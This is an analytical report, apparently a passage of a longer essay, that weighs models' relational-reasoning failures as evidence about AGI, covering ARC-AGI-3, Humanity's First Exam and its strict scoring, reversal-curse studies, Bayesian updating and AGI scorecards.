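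### Why ARC Prize does not call the result AGI

An October 2026 EconoTimes article on Astra's two results notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher one. ARC Prize calls Astra a major step forward but says it is not claiming that the model is AGI.

The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard when Astra came close. Its reason is that the games are narrow. They always respond to an action in the same way, have a fixed goal, and share the same format. Real work often has none of these features. An employee may have to decide what the goal should be, and a customer may react differently to the same email on two different days.

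ARC Prize's definition of AGI also sets a higher bar than the benchmark does. It requires a system to acquire *any* skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has met the efficiency part for one type of task if we count actions, but not if we count money. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. At those rates, one successful attempt at all 135 games would cost around $2,400. Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000 and covered only some of the games. The price of running models usually falls, so cost is a much weaker objection than the one about open-ended work.

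Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) lists the launch charts for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and none of them covers ARC-AGI-3. This may be because Astra's September score on the test was already close to the maximum, at least with the Provider Adapter.

The result is strong evidence that Astra can make elementary relational inferences from facts it has just discovered. It can work out that one thing affects another and use several such links in a plan. But everything it needs is in front of it or in its notes from the same session, so the result doesn't show whether it can reverse a fact it learned before the session.

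### Humanity's First Exam

A high average can also hide the occasional absurd mistake. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 544 prompts, some with pictures, designed to measure how often such mistakes happen. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge.

The researchers started from social media posts in which people showed new models failing at trivial tasks. They put together 500 trial prompts from these and other sources and used them to identify 23 abilities, such as counting objects and following formatting instructions. Then they wrote new prompts for each ability. Each prompt had to be easy to explain and easy for a person to solve, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from such a capable model.

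One example question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. Several models from different companies got it wrong.

The finished exam has 136 families of four prompts. In each family, three prompts change the wording, objects or layout of the first but keep its logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers gave each of 18 models every prompt six times, without web search or code execution. They left out multi-turn tasks so that the results would reflect the model and not its harness.

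On a single try, the top five models were right 96 to 98% of the time. When a model had to answer every question in a family correctly on repeated tries, the average of the top five fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

The stricter score is called "family pass^4". It builds on two standard measures, both also available in Scorio, a software library for scoring AI models. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which measures a model's best performance, while pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which measures its reliability. A family counts only if the model answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

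Each model answered every prompt six times, not four. The usual way to estimate pass^4 from six answers is to ask how likely it is that four of them, drawn at random, are all correct. If c of the six are correct, that probability is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things out of n. Applied to a family, the same method gives

family pass^4 = [C(c₁, 4) × C(c₂, 4) × C(c₃, 4) × C(c₄, 4)] / 15⁴

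because C(6, 4) = 15. The score for the exam is then the average over all families.

Suppose a model gets 23 of the 24 answers in a family right. For three of the prompts, all six answers are correct, so each contributes 15/15 = 1. For the fourth, five are correct, and C(5, 4) = 5, so it contributes 5/15. The model's score for the family is one third, although 96% of its answers were correct. A second mistake would lower the score to one ninth if it were on a different prompt, or one fifteenth if it were on the same prompt.

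The measure is therefore very strict, and a low score does not mean that a model is often wrong. If a model had a 98% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would have about a 72% chance (0.98¹⁶) of getting all 16 right. At 96% per answer, that chance would be about 52%.

The actual scores are much higher. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, which would give it about 70% on families if its mistakes were independent, but it scored 92.4%. Its mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a few families.

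The mistakes could be strongly clustered. Suppose that Astra made all of them in ten of the 136 families. To be wrong 2.2% of the time overall, it would have to be wrong about 30% of the time in those ten. It would almost never get 16 correct answers in a row there, so its family score would be about 126/136, or 93%, which is very close to the real figure. Other patterns could produce the same numbers, but they would all have to concentrate the mistakes in some way.

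Kim, Gu and colleagues found something similar in school maths problems whose numbers they could vary. The three models they describe, all smaller than the leading ones, made systematic mistakes on certain versions of a problem. GPT-4's mistakes on the Alice puzzle clustered in the same way.

Astra's remaining mistakes differ from GPT-4's in that they occur on families it can also get right. The top five models all reached 100% on family pass@4, which gives credit for succeeding at least once in four attempts. Psychologists would say that these models have the competence but that their performance falls short of it. GPT-3, by contrast, never reversed its facts about invented people, however often the researchers asked.

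### Mostly mistakes of seeing

About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. According to Faisal, misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for another 23%. Kelly and colleagues also found that letting a model reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. This makes sense, since more reasoning does not help much if the model has misread the picture.

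Some of these mistakes are about relations, such as which object is to the left of another, but they differ from the failures Marcus wrote about. If a model wrongly reports that a cup in a picture is to the left of a plate, and then infers that the plate is to the right of the cup, the error is in perception, not inference. To find a failure of relational inference, a test would have to check that the model had identified the first relation correctly and then ask for the second.

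The exam was supposed to include a category closer to this report's subject matter.

Structural analogy, in which a model has to see that A is to B as C is to D, was one of the 23 abilities, but the finished exam has no prompts for it. Kelly and colleagues report first prompts for all 23 abilities, and only 20 abilities remain in the exam, so the analogy prompts were apparently dropped later. One possible reason is that at least three of four human raters had to answer the first prompt of each family correctly, and raters could easily disagree on analogies because many have more than one defensible answer. Another is that newer models stopped failing them. In either case, the exam provides no evidence about structural analogy.

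Other kinds of reasoning also have few prompts. Causal and counterfactual reasoning has two families, and commonsense and physical reasoning has four. A model that failed one causal family would score 50% in that category. Only the overall results and those for the larger categories can be strong evidence of a model's ability.

### Prompts chosen because a model had failed them

Humanity's First Exam includes only prompts that at least one of five models answered incorrectly at least once in four attempts. The researchers applied this filter in May and June 2026 to avoid filling the exam with questions that every model already answered correctly. As a result, the scores don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

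The filter was easy to pass, though. Five models answered each prompt four times, and one mistake in those 20 answers was enough. If each answer had a 98% chance of being correct, a prompt would still pass about a third of the time. Many of the prompts may therefore have been fairly easy even for the models of that spring.

The choice of the five models, two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, could also affect the ranking. If new models inherit some weaknesses from older ones by the same company, the exam contains more prompts that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models. This might explain part of OpenAI's lead, but it can't explain why all 18 models did worse when they had to be right every time.

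Choosing prompts this way also makes it harder to compare results over time, because a prompt that a model once failed by bad luck will look easier the next time, even if the model has not improved. The researchers keep 432 of the 544 prompts private, which should at least prevent companies from training on the answers.

### Are people more reliable?

According to Faisal, the human raters were right 90.8% of the time on a single try. The best models were right 96 to 98% of the time, even though the researchers chose the questions because models fail them and people do not.

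The raters' results give no reason to think people would do better than Astra on the stricter score, which measures consistency. If mistakes were independent, a person who is right 90.8% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. People's mistakes probably cluster too, so the true figure would be higher, but it would have to be much higher to match Astra's 92.4%. A fair comparison would give the same people all four prompts in each family several times, with enough time in between to forget their answers.

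People and models may also make different kinds of mistakes. A rater who miscounts the mugs has probably looked too quickly and would correct the answer if asked to check. Checking helps less when a model misreads a picture, since longer reasoning brought only small gains on visual prompts. A supervisor can plan more easily for mistakes that checking would fix.

This matters for Marcus's claim that systems with such flaws should not run the world's software. A company that uses a model for thousands of simple tasks a day cares less about its average accuracy than about which tasks it gets wrong. If the mistakes cluster, one type of task may keep failing for months while most others succeed, and that type may not look difficult to the people who assigned it. They can only find it by testing many variations several times each, as Kelly and colleagues did.

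A model can score well on such a test and still lack a large part of what people mean by reliability. Every prompt in Humanity's First Exam states clearly what the model should do. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score on the exam, but Zvi reports that most feedback on the model has been negative, largely because it has trouble working out what users want.

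## What the cases share, and which results would count as evidence

Most of the relational failures shrink when a system can write out its reasoning, keep its notes or look up the relevant text. The table compares the cases, but the first and latest results in a row often come from different tests, so they show the direction of change better than its size.

| Task | Where the facts are | First result | Latest result | What helps | People |
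|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a new fact | Stored | 0% (GPT-3, 2023) | Near 0% (Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2026) | Retrieval a lot, written reasoning a little | Can recall learned pairs backwards, sometimes less well |
| Reversing a real fact | Stored | 33% (GPT-4, celebrities, 2023) | 74% (GPT-5, Wikipedia facts, 2026) | Written reasoning nearly closes the gap | No matched test |
| Reversing a stated fact | Prompt | About 100% (GPT-3, 2023) | Reliable on a harder test above about ten billion weights (2026) | No failure to remove | No matched test |
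| Joining two facts without written steps | Stored | Chance (invented couples, 2024) | 37–64% (real facts, 2026) | Written steps | Also use an intermediate step |
| Alice's brother | Prompt | 59% (GPT-4o), most models below 20% (2024) | Near 100% (o1-preview, 2024), large swings on variants (o3-mini, 2025) | Training to reason at length | Presumably easy |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Discovered in play | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, spring 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Keeping earlier reasoning | 48% on average, by OpenAI's estimate |
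| Humanity's First Exam | Prompt, often a picture | 85.8% on the strict family score (top five, 2026) | Too new for a trend | Longer reasoning, but little with pictures | 90.8% on a single try |

In most of these cases, a model can make the inference when the relevant facts appear together and something points to the connection. GPT-3 could reverse sentences in its prompt, most models could count the girls in Alice's family, and ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 identified what each action did in the game with the paint bucket. The models had trouble recalling a fact from memory or recognizing that two facts were related. Humanity's First Exam is an exception, because most mistakes on it come from misreading pictures.

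### Have failures on facts in the prompt been shorter-lived?

So far, models have improved quickly on some of these tests, but one failure has persisted. OpenAI's o1-preview solved the original Alice puzzle within a few months of its publication, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 62.7% within five months. Berglund and colleagues reported in September 2023 that models fail to reverse newly stored facts, and Coda-Forno and colleagues still found this failure in April 2026 in models with ordinary next-token training.

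The difference has a plausible explanation. Qin and colleagues point out that texts repeatedly describe the same relational structures with different names, so learning the general structure may help a model predict text. A single fact about an obscure person isn't repeated in this way. Song and colleagues cite an argument that larger models alone cannot solve this because of Zipf's law, by which a few words make up most of the text and most words are rare. If facts follow the same pattern, many will appear only a few times however much text a company collects, and perhaps in only one order.

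But the comparison is not quite fair, because only the Alice retests allowed the training method to change. Researchers retested the puzzle on new models, however the companies had trained them, and a new kind of training solved it. The reversal experiments hold the training method fixed at next-token prediction. When Lv and colleagues changed the training method in 2023, a small model could answer most of the reverse questions about names.

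A partial fix has therefore been available for almost as long as the failure has been known. Companies may not have adopted it because it would harm other abilities in a large model, or because their products work well enough without it. The first explanation would count against the claim that AGI is close, while the second would suggest that the failure hardly matters.

There is also less evidence on large models than the number of studies suggests. The studies that train models from scratch, which give the cleanest results, use small networks and artificial facts. Researchers have tested the repairs on models with up to about seven billion weights. The largest model known to have failed the controlled test is GPT-3, from 2020, and the newest is Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size Google has not disclosed. Both learned the facts through fine-tuning. No published study seems to show what happens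 when a leading model of late 2026 is pretrained on a fact stated in only one order.

### How far one failure should move a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and then learns that current models fail at some relational task. How far the belief should fall depends on the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the failure if AGI is near, divided by the probability of seeing it if AGI is not near. By Bayes' rule,

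odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A belief of 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. The table shows the calculation for two possible failures. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured such probabilities.

| | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if not | Ratio | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure expected either way | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 27% | 63% |
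| Failure expected mainly if AGI is far off | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 6% | 56% |

In the first row the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.36, a probability of about 27%. In the second they fall to 0.06, a probability of about 6%. The size of the drop does not depend on how foolish the mistake looks, since even an absurd mistake can be almost as likely four years before AGI as forty years before it.

The last column shows what happens if the model passes the test. When nearly everyone expects a failure, a success should change their views much more than a failure would. Someone who thought doing well at new games was a good sign of general intelligence, and who expected language models to keep failing at them, should therefore have changed their view considerably when Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores came out.

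Marcus and his opponents disagree about which row describes relational failures. One argument for the second row is that reversing a relation is so basic that any system within a few years of AGI would have mastered it long ago, as children do long before they can do an adult's job. The argument for the first row is that AI systems do not acquire abilities in the order that children do. They have often gone from very poor to very good at a task within a year, so a missing ability is weak evidence about what they will be able to do in five years.

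Results so far favour the first row for tasks that present all the facts. On ARC-AGI-3, near-zero scores were followed by success within months.

Stored facts are a harder case because the failure has lasted. But next-token training naturally produces this failure, so we should expect to see it for as long as companies train their models this way, whether or not AGI is near. The failure would belong in the second row if AGI required a different kind of learning and companies were unlikely to find one soon, which is Marcus's third premise. The calculation can't establish that premise, but it shows how much of his argument depends on it.

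The 2023 result surprised people, but that doesn't make it strong evidence, because a result can be surprising whether or not AGI is near. If it had a probability of 0.10 with AGI near and 0.12 otherwise, someone who thought there was a 30% chance that AGI is near should lower that only to about 26%.

### Do many failures add up?

Even if each failure is weak evidence, many together might be strong evidence. Ten independent failures like the one in the first row would multiply the odds by about 0.18 (0.84¹⁰), reducing a belief of 30% to about 7%.

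Marcus makes an informal version of this argument in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*. He cites the review by Song and colleagues, which he says found "Lots and lots of problems, everywhere they looked", and urges the industry to focus on alternatives to language models. He also discloses that he worked with Noah Goodman, one of the review's three authors, at his first startup.

The review covers failures ranging from counting and multiplication to guessing what other people believe and planning a robot's movements. Song and colleagues divide them into three kinds: fundamental failures, which come from how the models work; limitations in particular applications; and robustness problems, where a small change in a question changes the answer. They class the reversal curse and failures to combine facts as fundamental.

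The calculation with ten failures assumes that, once we know whether AGI is near, one failure does not make another more likely. But these failures are related. Song and colleagues attribute the reversal curse and several weaknesses in memory and attention at least partly to next-token prediction, and they link some biases to the way transformers process text. If all ten failures have the same cause, they may amount to little more than one observation, and the belief should stay close to 27%.

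This is awkward for Marcus, because he too thinks that many failures have one cause. The more accurate his diagnosis is, the less each new example adds to the case. A long list would still show that the problem affects many kinds of task, so fixing the failures on one kind would not be enough.

Selection bias is another problem. People use language models for so many tasks that researchers who look for weaknesses will find plenty whether or not AGI is near. A list of failures doesn't show how many tasks the models passed. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the literature may over-represent some types of failure, and don't try to settle whether models reason as people do.

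Some items on the list do not count against human-level intelligence. The review includes confirmation bias (favouring information that fits what one already assumes) and anchoring (giving too much weight to what one hears first), and people have both. Other items are disputed. A 2025 study found that accuracy on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi collapsed as they became more complex, but a critic objected that the experiment's design may have been unfair to the models. Many of the results are also old by the standards of the field. The review's examples of state-of-the-art models that get physics problems wrong are o1 and o3-mini, so it is weaker evidence about "the latest" systems than Marcus suggests.

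A better version of the argument would set the list of failures in advance. Song and colleagues propose regularly testing the latest models on benchmarks that preserve old failures, add new ones and keep at least some questions private. If most of the old failures persisted after several generations of models, that would support Marcus much more than a longer list of new failures would.

### Does uneven ability make a weakness uninformative?

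The opposite argument is that AI systems are so uneven that no single weakness means much. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence". The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote in 2023 that some of language models' behaviour appears intelligent and asked what kind of intelligence it is, if not human.

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a very clear example using the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random boards, had an algorithm solve each one, and trained a small language model to predict the moves. The model then solved all but two of 3,000 new boards, nearly always with the same moves the algorithm would have made.

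But when Bhatia gave the model a board that was one move from the solution, it made a few unnecessary moves and then tried to move a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. The model assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

The training data explains this. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million random boards most likely contains none.

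Yet every solution in the training data passes through a board that is one move from the end, so the model had been trained on the last move a million times. That move always came at the end of a long game, and presumably the model never saw such a board as the starting position. Similarly, a model may be able to use a stored fact only in the form it took in the training text.

A person who can't do the easy version of a task usually can't do the hard version either, but Bhatia's model shows why it is unsafe to assume the same of AI. A model that can't name an actor from his mother's name may still be good at mathematics or programming, though critics sometimes argue as if it couldn't be.

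The same reasoning also undermines inferring broad ability from a single success. If success on hard boards does not guarantee success on easy ones, then success on research mathematics does not guarantee that a model can do what any office worker can. And if AGI means matching capable people across most cognitive tasks, a system with many gaps is not AGI. Each gap that someone finds by accident makes it more likely that there are others. So a single weakness is poor evidence about a model's other abilities, but reasonable evidence about how broad they are.

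### A scorecard for AGI

How much a gap in breadth counts depends on how one adds up the scores for different abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-authored, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides human cognition into ten broad abilities, based on a widely used theory of intelligence testing, and scores each out of ten.

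| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Relational inference from facts in the prompt is part of on-the-spot reasoning. One sample question describes who knows whom and asks who is from Shanghai and has a master's degree. It belongs to the deduction part of the test, on which GPT-5 got full marks and GPT-4 got none.

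Remembering new facts falls under long-term memory storage. Four of its ten points are for associative memory, the ability to link previously unrelated pieces of information, such as recalling the name of someone met yesterday. GPT-5 scored zero because it does not retain what it learns between sessions. A model that can't recall such a link in either direction has already lost these points, so it loses no more points for failing to reverse the link. Facts from training mostly count as general knowledge, where GPT-5 scored nine. The failure that Marcus wrote about in 2023 therefore has almost no effect of its own on the score, even though memory is the biggest obstacle to AGI according to the scorecard.

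Hendrycks and colleagues also reject the usual remedy, which is to use one of a system's strengths to make up for a weakness. They call this a "capability contortion", and their examples are using very long prompts instead of memory, and retrieval instead of reliable recall. In their view, retrieval hides both a model's unreliable access to what it learned in training and its lack of a memory that grows with experience. If they are right, a system that answers a reverse question by searching for the name has not overcome the failure.

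This seems too strict as a matter of principle, since most users care whether a system can remember, not where it keeps the information. But Hendrycks and colleagues also object on practical grounds that long prompts take a lot of computation and work poorly for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. If a system with retrieval could do such tasks as well as a person, it would be hard to justify calling its memory a contortion.

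Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could have a total score of 90% with no long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They compare intelligence to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, but they add the scores, so strong parts can make up for weak ones. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere.

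*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with averages that give weak areas more influence. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root:

(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, unless the zero is replaced with a small number. For example, GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8, but the paper gives a geometric mean of 1.9.

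This method has the opposite fault. The strict geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores in the table is zero, because GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage. If it gained one point there and nothing else changed, the geometric mean would rise to about 49%, while the ordinary total would rise from 57% to 58%. Neither number is a good measure of how close GPT-5 is to AGI. Choosing between them largely means deciding whether one missing ability can disqualify a system, which is what Marcus and his opponents disagree about.

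In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) use the scorecard to forecast progress toward AGI. They think we should judge how near AGI is by what models still can't do and how hard each gap will be to close. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps. They think long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough, but only one about as big as the first reasoning models. Khoja, who also worked on the scorecard, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, which dates from October 2025, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

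A critic can accept that memory is the main gap and still doubt that closing it will take a breakthrough of the expected size. A system could also lose all four points for associative memory and still score 96%, above the 95% threshold, so Khoja's forecast could come true while a weakness much like the one Marcus described remained.

### The case that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in a Nature comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that current language models already have general intelligence despite their remaining gaps. On this view, a relational failure can show that AGI has weaknesses, as people do, but not that it is far away.

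Johnson, who summarises the argument for the University of California, says they first argue that general intelligence need not be perfect, cover every task, work like a human mind or exceed human ability. They then describe increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy. The next includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and they think leading models have reached it. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because very few people achieve it either.

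They infer general intelligence from performance, as we do with other people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their principle that "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." This is the reverse of Marcus's argument and has the same weakness. If a model passes many exams because it trained on a huge number of exam-like texts, those successes are related, and twenty of them are much weaker evidence than twenty independent ones.

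Chen and colleagues' reply to another objection bears more directly on stored facts. Critics complain that language models need far more examples than children do, and they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. This is a good answer when the slow learner ends up with the same skill, but it works less well for a model that has read a fact in only one order. That model has not yet learned to use the fact in the other direction and may never see the text it would need.

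Several philosophers who commented on the Daily Nous post were unconvinced. Daniel Story pointed out that the article starts with a definition based on almost all human cognitive abilities, then dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* goes further and attributes such claims to a basic confusion about what strong performance shows.

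Tim Maudlin argued that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should consider everything we know about how the system produces that behaviour. An enormous table of prepared answers could hold a conversation without understanding any of it. We trust the inference more with people because we know they have human brains and are not cheating. If he is right, the reversal experiments could matter even when the effect on a system's scores is tiny, because they reveal something about how it stores knowledge. But they are still a long way from showing that the system works like a table of answers. Models can reverse new facts given in a prompt. A large enough table could also do this in principle, but it would be far too big to build, so the models must do it in some other way.

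Critics sometimes change their definitions too. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* complains that Marcus helped write the scorecard but turned to the ten tasks in his bet when the debate about Astra began. It adds that several of those tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. His own complaint about Jensen Huang's announcement, that it came with "no evidence and no definitions", was fair. A relational failure would be easier to judge if both sides chose one definition and kept to it after the results came in.

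### What a decisive test would look like

No test could settle a dispute about definitions. But a good experiment could show whether the failure to use stored facts is real in the best systems, whether people share it, and whether it lasts. It would need to do the following:

1. Teach new, invented facts in one order only. Each relation should have a proper inverse and a single right answer, as with married couples. Another group of facts should appear only in the opposite order, and a third in both.
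2. Match the frequencies. Every fact should appear equally often, and the model should practise producing every name, so that an unfamiliar name cannot explain a failure.
3. Ask the same questions with the facts in the prompt. A model that fails here has a problem with the relation as well as with memory.
4. Ask each question several times in several wordings, and require an answer from memory instead of offering options. With 200 facts in a group, an accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.
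5. Teach the same facts to people, some with a few repetitions and some with many, and compare people and models that do equally well in the trained order.
6. Test each system without written reasoning, with it, and with the ability to search its training documents. Some tasks should depend on a fact that nobody mentions. For example, a system might have to choose a supplier after learning, in the unhelpful order, that a client's main rival owns one of the candidates.
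7. Repeat the test on several generations of models from the same company, with the facts in the pretraining data and the questions kept private. Only the companies can do this with their leading models.
8. Have both sides publish their predictions beforehand, including how probable they consider each result if AGI is near and if it is not.

A simple measure would compare the same kind of question across the two training orders:

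R = accuracy on facts taught in the opposite order / accuracy on facts taught in the order of the question

If the order of teaching makes no difference, R is 1. When questions gave GPT-3 a description and asked for the name, R was 0 (0.0% / 96.7%). This measure is fairer than comparing forward and backward questions directly, because names are easier to produce than long descriptions.

| Result | What it would support |
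|---|---|
| R is high in people but near zero in every generation of models, and search does not help when nobody mentions the fact | Marcus's view that the gap is real, lasting and important |
| R rises to the human level without any special change in training | The view that such failures disappear with ordinary progress |
| R rises only after a company changes how it trains its models | Marcus's view that a new idea was necessary, but also the view that it was within reach |
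| R stays near zero, but systems with search do as well as people on every task | The view that AGI does not need this ability |
| R is low in people too | The view that the test never measured a requirement for human-level intelligence |

The published predictions matter because the result alone would not determine the likelihood ratio. If R were still zero in 2028, Marcus could call it a failure that no system close to AGI would show, and his opponents could say they had expected it. Suppose Marcus had given that result a probability of 0.1 if models are close to AGI and 0.7 if they are not, and his opponents had given it 0.8 and 0.95. We could then at least calculate how much each side should change its view. Both sides would also have to say in advance how much a success would change their view, so a careless prediction could commit them to a larger change than they would want to accept.

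Several tests meet part of this specification. The 2023 experiment with invented people comes closest for stored facts, because it teaches new facts in controlled orders and includes a control with the facts in the prompt. Chaudhry and colleagues improved on it by having the model practise every name and by testing a newer model with written reasoning. Neither study tested human participants, and both relied on fine-tuning. ImplicitHop compares how well much larger models use facts from memory and facts in the prompt, but its memory test uses real facts, so nobody knows in what order or how often they appeared in training.

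ARC-AGI-3 has human players, unpublished games, results from several generations of models, and scores with more than one harness. Humanity's First Exam adds repeated runs and families of related questions. Both would be good examples of how to run the test, though neither measures what a system can do with a fact it learned in training. Human participants would be the easiest part to add, since Navarro and Wasserman recruited theirs online.
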